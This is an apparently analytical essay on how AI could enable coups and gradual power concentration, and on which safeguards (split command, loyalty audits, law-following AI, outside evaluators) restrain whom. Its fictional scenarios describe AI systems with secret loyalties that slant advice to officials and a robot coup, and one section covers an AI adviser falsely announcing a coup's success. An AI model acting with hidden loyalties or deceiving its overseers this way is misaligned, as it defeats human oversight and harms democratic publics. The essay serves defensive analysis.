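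Hadshar is more interested in this route than in robot armies. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar said companies with very capable AI might make deals with other powerful groups, giving them what they want in exchange for being left alone, or turn public opinion against opponents. Elections would continue, but party insiders would choose the candidates with the help of AI from large technology companies, and the candidates would compete over how much money to give voters who no longer had jobs. Meanwhile, a small group would decide foreign policy and investment. Davidson agrees that wealth and control of information matter, but gives them less weight.

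AI could make money more politically useful by making it easier to turn into labour. A billionaire today can't hire as many people as they like, because suitable workers take time to find, some refuse the work, and large organisations are hard to manage. AI workers would have fewer of these limits, although they would still need computer chips.

The resource curse could also give AI companies influence, if the state came to depend on them for most of its income. By Hadshar's rough figures, oil brings in about 30 percent of government revenue in Norway, 70 percent in the Gulf states and 90 percent in Equatorial Guinea. Of these, only Norway is a healthy democracy. One explanation is that it had strong institutions before it found oil, in which case other established democracies could probably cope with AI wealth too. Another is that 30 percent is too little to do much damage. In that case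 Norway's example gives little reason to expect democracies to cope with AI wealth, because Hadshar expects AI eventually to account for nearly all revenue. With so few cases, it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

Hadshar, in *Extreme power concentration*, describes how these pressures might combine in a fictional company called Apex AI:

- In 2029 its AI begins to do research as well as human scientists. The US government, afraid of China, puts all AI development under a council of officials and company executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's software.
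- By 2032 AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. The president wants to block a merger that would give Apex control of 60 percent of the computing power behind American AI. The council's economic models predict disaster if the president does so, and the proposal dies.
- By 2035 Apex's systems draft most of the council's proposals, evaluate the options and filter what its other members see. The executives could seize control outright, but they have no need to.

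Apex gains much of its influence lawfully, including the council seats and a large part of the tax base. But the council's systems all run on Apex's technology and have a secret loyalty to Apex, quietly furthering its interests in ways weaker models can't detect. Selling such systems to a government would probably be fraud, even if no law specifically forbids making them. Without their slanted advice, the president might well have blocked the merger. The scenario shows how a company could gain great influence lawfully, but Apex relies on deception to turn that influence into control.

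Stix and colleagues suggest that much of this could happen without anyone intending it. A government might use a company's AI for one important task after another because it works well, until it can't manage without the company. Executives who began with harmless aims may also gradually start using their position for personal ends. Neither process has a clear starting point or an obvious moment to object.

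At least one company has come to govern a large territory. The English East India Company traded in India for about a century and a half before it won decisive battles with its own army. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal. The company had gained importance gradually, but it had to fight a war before it could govern. Britain's parliament began to supervise it more closely in 1773 and took over its territories in 1858.

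### Would a government let this happen?

Some people who work on AI safety doubt that a company could gather enough force to challenge a state, either secretly or gradually, before the government noticed and intervened. They think it would be much easier to work through the existing government, because it has the security forces and people are used to obeying it. Foreign conquerors have tended to do the same. The American occupation of Japan governed through the emperor and the existing bureaucracy and went fairly smoothly, whereas dismantling the Iraqi state in 2003 led to chaos.

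The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic partly supports this view, since the government could ban the company's products and switch to another supplier almost immediately. But the government would have had much less freedom to do this if one company had been far ahead of the rest.

The objection is also strong against a private army but rather weak against the influence that Hadshar describes. Officials would see a company filling warehouses with armed robots and would have every reason to stop it, though they might not see a leap in software. Lobbying and government contracts are often public, but officials who see a company's influence growing may have no offence to charge it with, and legislators who depend on its money or technology may not want to act.

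A company leader who helps a president stay in power also doesn't need to act suddenly, because the leader can benefit from the president's appointments and decrees. But the president may drop the leader once the government has the AI systems it wants. Legal promises would offer little protection by then, because the two of them would have weakened the courts that might enforce those promises.

A company leader could also join the government. In another of Forethought's scenarios, the US government merges all frontier AI work into one project and gives a fictional scientist, Nathan Reeves, broad authority over it. Reeves gradually replaces the human researchers with AI that answers only to him. Fearing that Pentagon officials will misuse the technology, he has his AI workforce make future systems secretly loyal to him, and the armed forces adopt these systems. When the president tries to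 escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has robots surround the White House. Like the Communist ministers in Czechoslovakia, he controls part of the state, prepares slowly from inside it and then takes power quickly.

### Staff with access and no authority

Employees of an AI company have few legal powers to build on. However, some help shape how a model behaves or can use versions with few safeguards. Their access may be as useful as an executive's, but the company can revoke it quickly.

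Their opportunity may also be shrinking. Forethought expects companies to restrict their most dangerous models to fewer people and, once AI can develop AI, to need far fewer researchers. An employee who wanted to misuse access would therefore have reason to do it soon. But capable AI could also do work that used to require accomplices, and a smaller group can keep a secret for longer, as calculated earlier.

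A rough calculation can combine the two effects. Each conspirator again has a 1 percent chance per month of exposing the plot, which is an invented figure. The plot also depends on one employee's access, and each month the employee has a 3 percent chance of losing that access by changing jobs or for some other reason.

| Conspirators | Months | Chance that the plot is secret and access remains |
|---|---|---|
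| 20 | 6 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 12 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 34 | 0.25 |

A lone insider could prepare for almost three years and still have as good a chance of lasting as twenty people who prepared for six months. But about three-quarters of the lone insider's monthly risk comes from losing access, which having fewer accomplices does not reduce. If the company changed people's duties often enough to raise the monthly chance of losing access from 3 percent to 10 percent, the lone insider's chance of lasting a year would fall from 0.62 to 0.25. AI might therefore let insiders prepare for longer, but only while their employers let them keep their access.

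A real insider may also need accomplices, because Davidson thinks a plot to give a model a secret loyalty would ideally include both people who shape its behaviour and people who test it. Employees also can't decide which customers the company sells to, and a hidden loyalty in its model is useless for taking over an army that buys from a competitor. For most employees, the realistic choice is probably between quickly misusing whatever access they have and making no attempt.

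### Officers

Military officers have more authority than a company's staff, because they command units and influence promotions. Some also influence what the army buys. Forethought suggests that a senior official could misuse procurement to build up what amounts to a personal guard. If each purchase looked ordinary, an officer could do this gradually while appearing to do the job. But somebody else usually approves the budget, and the head of government can dismiss an officer who seems to be acquiring robots for this purpose.

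Forethought's military-coup scenario is much quicker. Most of an army relies on the same AI system for strategic advice. During a foreign crisis, a few senior officers become convinced that the civilian government is endangering the country. They take control of the system and use it to tell everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. The officers then secure the main government buildings and meet no serious opposition.

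Singh calls this tactic "making a fact", though here an AI adviser replaces the radio station. It could work better than a broadcast, since officers would hear the news from a source they consult every day. But it could fail if the president reached people another way, as happened in 2016 after Turkish plotters captured a television station. An army that used several independent AI advisers would be harder to fool, because their answers would conflict.

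Robots that follow any order from their commander could remove the need for this kind of persuasion, because they wouldn't wait to see what other units do. A general who commanded such robots would have less need to act quickly. But if the robots were loyal only to the president, generals might attempt a coup before the robots replaced their soldiers.

The pace of military purchasing affects both officers and companies. Armies usually adopt new technology slowly, which gives them time to check it. Hadshar doesn't find this very reassuring, because competition with another country could end the delay abruptly, as when the Manhattan Project produced an atomic bomb within a few years. An army that had put off adopting AI would also have little experience of vetting it. A rushed deployment might give a plotter only a brief opportunity, and so a strong reason to act suddenly.

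### The four positions compared

These are predictions for people who want to take power, which most people in all four positions presumably don't.

| | Head of government | Company leader | Staff member | Military officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal levers** | Appointments, decrees, prosecutions and budgets | Hiring, budgets and training decisions inside the company, contracts and lobbying outside it | Almost none | Command, influence over promotions and sometimes purchasing |
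| **Access to AI** | Has to obtain it from companies or a state project | Exclusive access by default | Sometimes deep, but the employer can cancel it | Whatever the army uses, within the officer's clearance |
| **Main obstacle** | Courts, legislators and officials who refuse orders | Keeping a loyalty hidden, and a state that can regulate or replace the company | Loss of access before the plan is ready | Dismissal, and other officers who won't join |
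| **Predicted tempo** | Gradual, unless blocked or short of time | Gradual in gaining influence, sudden in seizing the state | Sudden, perhaps after long secret preparation | Sudden, perhaps after gradual gains through purchasing |

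## Which safeguards work against gradual takeovers, and which against sudden ones?

When soldiers arrived at South Korea's National Assembly on the night of 3 December 2024, it was obvious what was happening. Legislators had to get inside and vote down President Yoon's declaration of martial law. Hungary's opposition had sixteen years to respond to Orbán, but measures such as a new retirement age for judges gave it no obvious reason to hold mass protests on any particular day.

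A sudden attempt to take power is easy to recognize but leaves opponents almost no time to respond, so the safeguards against it must already be in place. These include soldiers who know they may refuse an illegal order, and command arrangements that keep one person from moving the whole army. When the attempt is gradual, opponents have plenty of time but disagree about when to act. They need newspapers and courts that will still work in five years, and an election they can still win.

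Simple rules can help with the disagreement, because breaking one gives everybody the same signal at once. Term limits may be the best example, because nearly every voter understands them. But most of the incumbents in Zhu's data who tried to get around a term limit succeeded.

### When to resist an incumbent

Opponents can try to remove an incumbent early or hold on until the next election. Cleary and Öztürk compare these choices in five countries where an outsider candidate or party won office and then began to weaken the checks on the executive. They call opposition "moderate" if it tries to block a particular measure and "radical" if it tries to remove the leader before the term ends and without an election. The labels depend more on the aim than on legality, so a lawsuit against a decree is moderate while one to ban the ruling party is radical.

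In all five countries, opponents were mostly moderate during the leader's first term. According to leaked minutes, Turkey's top generals met secretly in December 2003 because they feared that Erdoğan's party would dismantle the constitution, but they couldn't agree on what to do. Twenty days later they invited Erdoğan to a briefing and asked what he had meant by comparing democracy to a streetcar that you leave when you reach your stop.

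The countries diverged after the incumbents won a second election.

| Country | What opponents did after the second defeat | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ecuador | Kept to elections, court cases and protests against particular policies | Correa did not run in 2017, and his successor reversed some of his changes |
| Bolivia | Did much the same until a disputed election in 2019 | Evo Morales resigned after the military suggested it |
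| Thailand | Boycotted the 2006 election and appealed to the king and the army | The army removed Thaksin Shinawatra in a coup |
| Turkey | A prosecutor tried to ban the ruling party in 2008, and officers attempted a coup in 2016 | Erdoğan took over |
| Venezuela | Tried to force Chávez out, including by a coup in 2002 | Chávez took over |

Turkey shows how a failed attempt to remove an incumbent can strengthen him. In 2008 the Constitutional Court narrowly decided to cut the public funding of Erdoğan's ruling party instead of banning it. When rumours of a second case spread in 2010, the party put a reform of the judiciary to a referendum. Many liberals and European Union officials backed the reform because they thought the courts had overstepped, and Erdoğan later used his influence over the courts to prosecute opponents. Turkey's defences against a sudden takeover defeated the 2016 coup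 within hours, but Erdoğan, who called the coup "a gift from God", used its failure to speed up his gradual takeover. His government expelled around 100,000 public servants and, nine months after the coup, narrowly won a referendum on a much stronger presidency.

Ecuador's opposition took care not to give Correa such an opportunity. When a crowd in Guayaquil chanted for him to go, the city's mayor, Jaime Nebot, who was leading the protest, told them they would have to remove him at the ballot box. Correa backed his former vice-president, Lenín Moreno, in 2017, apparently expecting to keep some influence. Moreno broke with him, and Ecuador restored term limits in 2018.

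With only five cases, Cleary and Öztürk can't tell what decides whether a radical attempt brings the leader down or leaves the leader stronger. In Bolivia, the opposition used legal means and won a 2016 referendum that kept term limits in place, but the constitutional court let Morales run again anyway. Waiting for an election is therefore a poor plan if the incumbent can ignore the result. When Morales fell, Cleary and Öztürk thought autocracy was the likely result. Instead, Bolivia held an election in October 2020, Morales's party won, and the interim government handed over power, so an irregular removal may do less lasting damage than they feared.

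Waiting for the next election also works only if the incumbent can't complete the takeover first. Cleary and Öztürk expect the opposition to lose some power with every successful step, so waiting would weaken it even at the usual pace. If AI speeds up the takeover, the incumbent may complete it before an election three years away, unless a court can quickly suspend the incumbent's measures or the legislature can refuse to fund them.

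### Why a few democracies recovered

On V-Dem's measure, democracies seldom survive once a serious decline has begun. *Democracy in Trouble* (Williamson, Akor and Edgell, 2024) finds that only ten of the 75 declines completed between 1900 and 2022 stopped short of breakdown. *How democracies prevail*, which used an earlier version of the data, found a higher survival rate, so these figures change when V-Dem revises its scores. *Why Democracies Survive*, using a century of evidence, finds instead that democracies survived backsliding more often than they broke down. The findings probably differ because the studies define backsliding differently, since democracies are more likely to recover from small declines than from large ones.

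The two camps also disagree about wealth. *Why Democracies Survive* treats economic development as one of the main protections. *How democracies prevail* finds that richer democracies are less likely to start declining but no more likely to survive a decline that has started. Strong judicial constraints are associated with both kinds of resilience. If that is right, wealth may not protect a democracy once its leader has begun to dismantle the courts.

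To see how survivors differed from failures, Williamson and colleagues removed declines that lasted less than three years or began with an open seizure of power. They also dropped Moldova, where oligarchs had captured the state, and Lesotho, where an attempted self-coup and an attempted military coup set off the crisis. That left five survivors. They matched each with the failed democracy that was closest to it in starting year and initial democracy score:

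- India from 1971 with Sri Lanka from 1970
- Bulgaria from 2001 with India from 2000
- Ecuador from 2007 with Turkey from 2005
- South Korea from 2008 with Hungary from 2006
- Slovenia from 2011 with Hungary again

Incumbents used much the same methods in the democracies that survived as in those that failed, and all of them put pressure on the media and civil society. The survivors differed in that their leaders made serious mistakes. Indira Gandhi misjudged how much the Emergency had damaged her popularity, called an election while it was still in force, and lost. In South Korea, President Park Geun-hye's corruption led to her impeachment and a criminal conviction. Journalists exposed corruption or mismanagement in all five surviving democracies, and protests followed. In most of the failed democracies, leaders avoided such a crisis or survived it, often by turning voters against minorities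 or other supposed enemies.

It is easy to call a leader's action a mistake after he has fallen. Erdoğan's government used lethal force against protesters in Istanbul's Gezi Park in 2013 and survived, but if he had fallen, the crackdown might now look like the mistake that caused it. The matched countries also differed at the start. Ecuador was clearly ahead of Turkey on seven of 23 measures of democratic quality and behind on one, according to Williamson and colleagues' online appendix. South Korea's score stopped falling in 2014, two years before the legislature impeached Park, so her impeachment can't explain why the decline stopped, though it may explain the recovery.

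Williamson and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions are tentative because they rest on nine cases and a somewhat arbitrary threshold. They compare Hungary, as a democracy that broke down, with two that survived. That classification follows V-Dem, which dates Hungary's breakdown to 2018, but Hungarians voted Orbán out in 2026, which complicates the case.

Park's removal also qualifies the advice to wait. The legislature and the Constitutional Court removed her before her term ended, after evidence of crimes persuaded many members of her own party. They used a constitutional procedure, which is quite different from asking the army to step in. An opposition that wants to remove a leader early probably does best with a charge that some of the leader's own supporters accept.

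If exposure turns a leader's mistake into a crisis, journalists are an important safeguard against gradual takeovers. Incumbents seem to know this and tend to attack the media and civil society early. Outside support for a newspaper therefore helps more in the first year of a takeover than in the fifth, when a friend of the government may own it.

### Whom the proposed AI safeguards restrain

Forethought proposes many measures against AI-enabled coups and groups them by who should carry them out. Grouping them instead by whom they restrain shows that a measure against one kind of actor may do little against another.

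Some safeguards are aimed mainly at heads of government. Forethought wants orders to military AI to pass through several officials or require approval from several senior officers, perhaps with judges able to veto them. It also wants no individual to control enough systems to stage a coup. Dividing command this way mostly guards against sudden attempts, by officers as well as presidents. A separate rule would bar government AI from serving a party or consolidating the power of the officials who run it. This is one of the few proposals that would restrain a leader who takes power gradually.

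Measures aimed at companies deal mostly with secret loyalty, where the attempt may look sudden but the preparation takes years. Auditors would examine the model, its training data and ideally the code and its full editing history, where a hidden loyalty might leave traces. Different teams would control different stages of development, and several people would review all the code. The company would also take a digital fingerprint of each finished model and store copies in several safe places, so that anyone could check whether the model was later altered. Forethought insists that security has to hold against the most senior executives, who are best placed to demand an exception.

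Sharing access to strong models would restrain both companies and governments, but how widely to share them depends on what they can do. Forethought would share strategic capabilities widely, so that an opposition party could use them too. It would give hacking capabilities first to the people who defend critical systems, and it would keep military capabilities restricted, with several government bodies overseeing them.

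Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections. The table's last column is a judgement about who could remove them.

| Measure | Mainly restrains | Works best against | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split command of military AI | Head of government, officers | Sudden attempts | The head of government, unless a statute requires it |
| No partisan use of government AI | Head of government | Gradual attempts | The executive if it is only a policy, a loyal legislature if it is law |
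| Audits for secret loyalty | Company leaders and staff | Long preparation for a sudden attempt | The company, unless a law or contract requires them |
| Security against executives | Company leaders and staff | The same | Company leaders |
| Several suppliers of military AI | Company leaders | Sudden attempts | The government that buys the systems |
| Shared access to strong models | Companies and governments | Both | Whoever controls the models |

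In most rows, the person with the most reason to remove the measure has at least some power to do it. Forethought still expects the measures to help. Many people who would seize power if given an easy chance won't spend years creating one, so a modest obstacle may stop most attempts. Measures that impose little burden are also harder to argue against. An executive can plausibly complain that a review delays every experiment by a week, but storing a fingerprint causes no such delay.

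A supplier's terms restrain a government only if other good suppliers insist on similar ones, or if changing supplier takes a long time. Contracts are supposed to be among the hardest measures to remove because a government can't rewrite them on its own, but the Pentagon got around Anthropic's terms by turning to OpenAI. Having several suppliers protects the state against a disloyal company, but it also helps the state avoid a company that refuses its requests.

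A patient incumbent can also undo the defences against a sudden attempt before making one. Suppose that five officers each control a fifth of an army's robots, that a coup needs any three of them, and that each would join with probability *p*. If they decide independently, the chance of getting at least three is

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

Suppose command of the military's robots is split among five officers, a coup needs at least three of them, and each would independently join with probability 0.2. The chance of a successful coup is then about 0.06, compared with 0.2 if one such officer commanded all the robots. But if the president spends two years replacing the five with loyalists who would each join with probability 0.8, the chance rises to 0.94, compared with 0.8 for a single loyalist. (The numbers are invented, and real officers watch each other, which makes five of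 them behave more like one.) Whether splitting command helps therefore depends on who appoints the commanders. It would be safer if the legislature had to confirm them, or if their terms didn't all end under the same president.

A single national AI project would weaken several safeguards at once. There would be no rival company to supply independent systems or check the project's models. Forethought adds that the project couldn't reliably audit itself, because the AI systems doing the audit might have the same hidden loyalty as the systems they audit. It recommends avoiding centralization unless other dangers make it necessary, and says that courts, legislative committees and ideally allied countries should oversee any such project.

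### What law-following AI would allow

One of Forethought's main recommendations is that AI systems should follow the law and refuse to help anyone break it. This would be a strong defence against an ordinary military coup, because military robots would refuse to take part. Their refusal also wouldn't depend on which side seemed to be winning, so a plotter couldn't gain their support by capturing a television station.

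The rule does much less against an incumbent who breaks no law. A law-following system would help Orbán's government lower the retirement age for judges, and would follow the new law once it passed. It would also withdraw state advertising from a critical newspaper if the ministry had the authority.

Some sudden takeovers are legal, so robots that follow the law wouldn't necessarily refuse to take part in them. Such robots might well have joined in the arrests on the night Indira Gandhi's emergency began in 1975.

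Sometimes courts can't settle whether an order is legal before it has to be obeyed or refused. When Yoon declared martial law in 2024, he said he was using a constitutional power, and South Korea's Constitutional Court took four months to rule that he had violated the constitution and remove him from office. Robots outside the National Assembly would have had to decide within minutes whether to obey. A designer could have them stand still whenever an order's legality is in doubt. That would have helped in Seoul, but an enemy could exploit it in a war, and a government facing an armed revolt would not want its robots to wait for a court ruling.

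The rule also depends on independent courts, because courts decide what the law is. Djuve found that incumbent takeovers are most likely where courts and legislatures are moderately strong. In such countries, a president may need only a few appointments to get a court that approves everything, and an army that follows the law would then follow the president.

Some dangerous acts need their own prohibition because they may be legal. Forethought, for example, would train AI to refuse to help give a model a secret loyalty, whatever the law says. It also suggests that AI systems should alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. This could catch a plotter who asks outright, but an incumbent's requests would look like ordinary government work. A model that sees one request at a time could miss the pattern, as could a critic who sees one new law at a time. Forethought acknowledges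 that some misuse becomes visible only across many sessions, so it wants companies to keep logs and review them.

### What the companies' own rules cover

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a description of how they want their models to behave, and the descriptions differ on how much a model should judge for itself.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, from January 2026, addresses power that is lawful but illegitimate. Anthropic wants Claude's refusals to provide the check that refusals by soldiers, officials and citizens used to provide. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* points out that Claude should refuse even when the request comes from Anthropic. Claude is meant to judge whether an attempt to gain power is legitimate by considering whether the process is fair, whether the resulting power remains subject to checks such as courts and elections, and whether the people involved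 act openly. Its support for checks and balances shouldn't depend on whether the law requires them. Helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society is one of a few things that Claude must never do, whatever its instructions.

In principle, this covers some cases that a law-following rule would miss. A package of laws that removed every check on a prime minister would fail the accountability test even if parliament had voted for all of it. In practice, Claude would have to recognise the package from a request to draft one clause, perhaps one about judges' pensions, and most such requests are innocent. If it refused too readily, it would obstruct elected governments entitled to reform their courts, and would strengthen Hegseth's complaint about an unelected company with a veto.

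OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) relies more on listing forbidden harms. Its red lines rule out using the company's models for grave violence, persecution or mass surveillance, and OpenAI also promises not to allow uses that erode people's participation in civic life. These rules would cover a massacre of protesters and many of the surveillance programmes an aspiring autocrat might want. They are less clear about a government that packs a court peacefully. The August 2026 update doesn't seem to have changed this, since the main changes listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) concern matters such as teenagers and false premises.

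OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) defends giving models less discretion. It argues that if OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey by the company's own view of what is good for society, it would be adjudicating morality at a very broad level. This worry is fair, because a model that refuses whatever its maker considers illegitimate gives the maker influence over every government that uses it. But a model with little discretion leaves more of the decision to whoever gives the instructions, and in a gradual takeover that is the incumbent.

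Both documents are weaker as restraints on the companies that wrote them. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* observed that in an earlier version, whoever was at the top level of the chain of command could change the other rules. Lawfare makes a related objection to Anthropic's use of the word "constitution". A political constitution limits the ruler to protect the ruled, whereas Anthropic wrote its document mainly for Claude to read. A chief executive who wanted a loyal model could have engineers train one on a different text while leaving the reassuring published version unchanged.

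Anthropic also wrote the constitution for its general-access models, and some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. The Pentagon had been using special versions of Claude. A refusal would matter most in military systems, so the public needs to know which rules those versions follow. Forethought recommends sharing the full rules for military models with several trusted bodies and publishing a redacted version.

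### Outside evaluators and the White House accord

Written rules restrain a company better if outsiders can check whether it follows them. In October and November 2026, outsiders gained more access to two leading companies.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own employees'. It compared the six to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto them. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

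OpenAI followed in mid-November. According to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire will each work inside the company within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These agreements restrain company leaders and their staff. An evaluator who works in the building might notice an executive using a powerful model without supervision, or a training run that nobody can explain. Publishing a few weeks late wouldn't matter much if the problem were a loyalty that takes years to spread, but it could matter a great deal if someone were about to act. Since the companies chose to grant the access, they may also be able to withdraw it. Withdrawing it would at least give a clear signal, which gradual takeovers usually lack, as long as the evaluators were free to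 announce it and somebody else was ready to respond.

The evaluators can do little to stop a president from taking more power. They may find that a model would obey an illegal order, but they have no say in which orders the government gives or whom it appoints to command its robots.

Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump on 29 September 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) In December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

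The accord reaches more companies than the evaluator agreements, and a company that pulled out would have to explain itself to the White House. Whether it helps against secret loyalties depends on the standards. Auditors might find a secret loyalty if they can inspect training data and code, but not if they only check that a safety team exists.

All these duties fall on companies. They give the executive more oversight of AI developers but place no new limit on its own use of AI, even though heads of government are among the groups Forethought worries about most.
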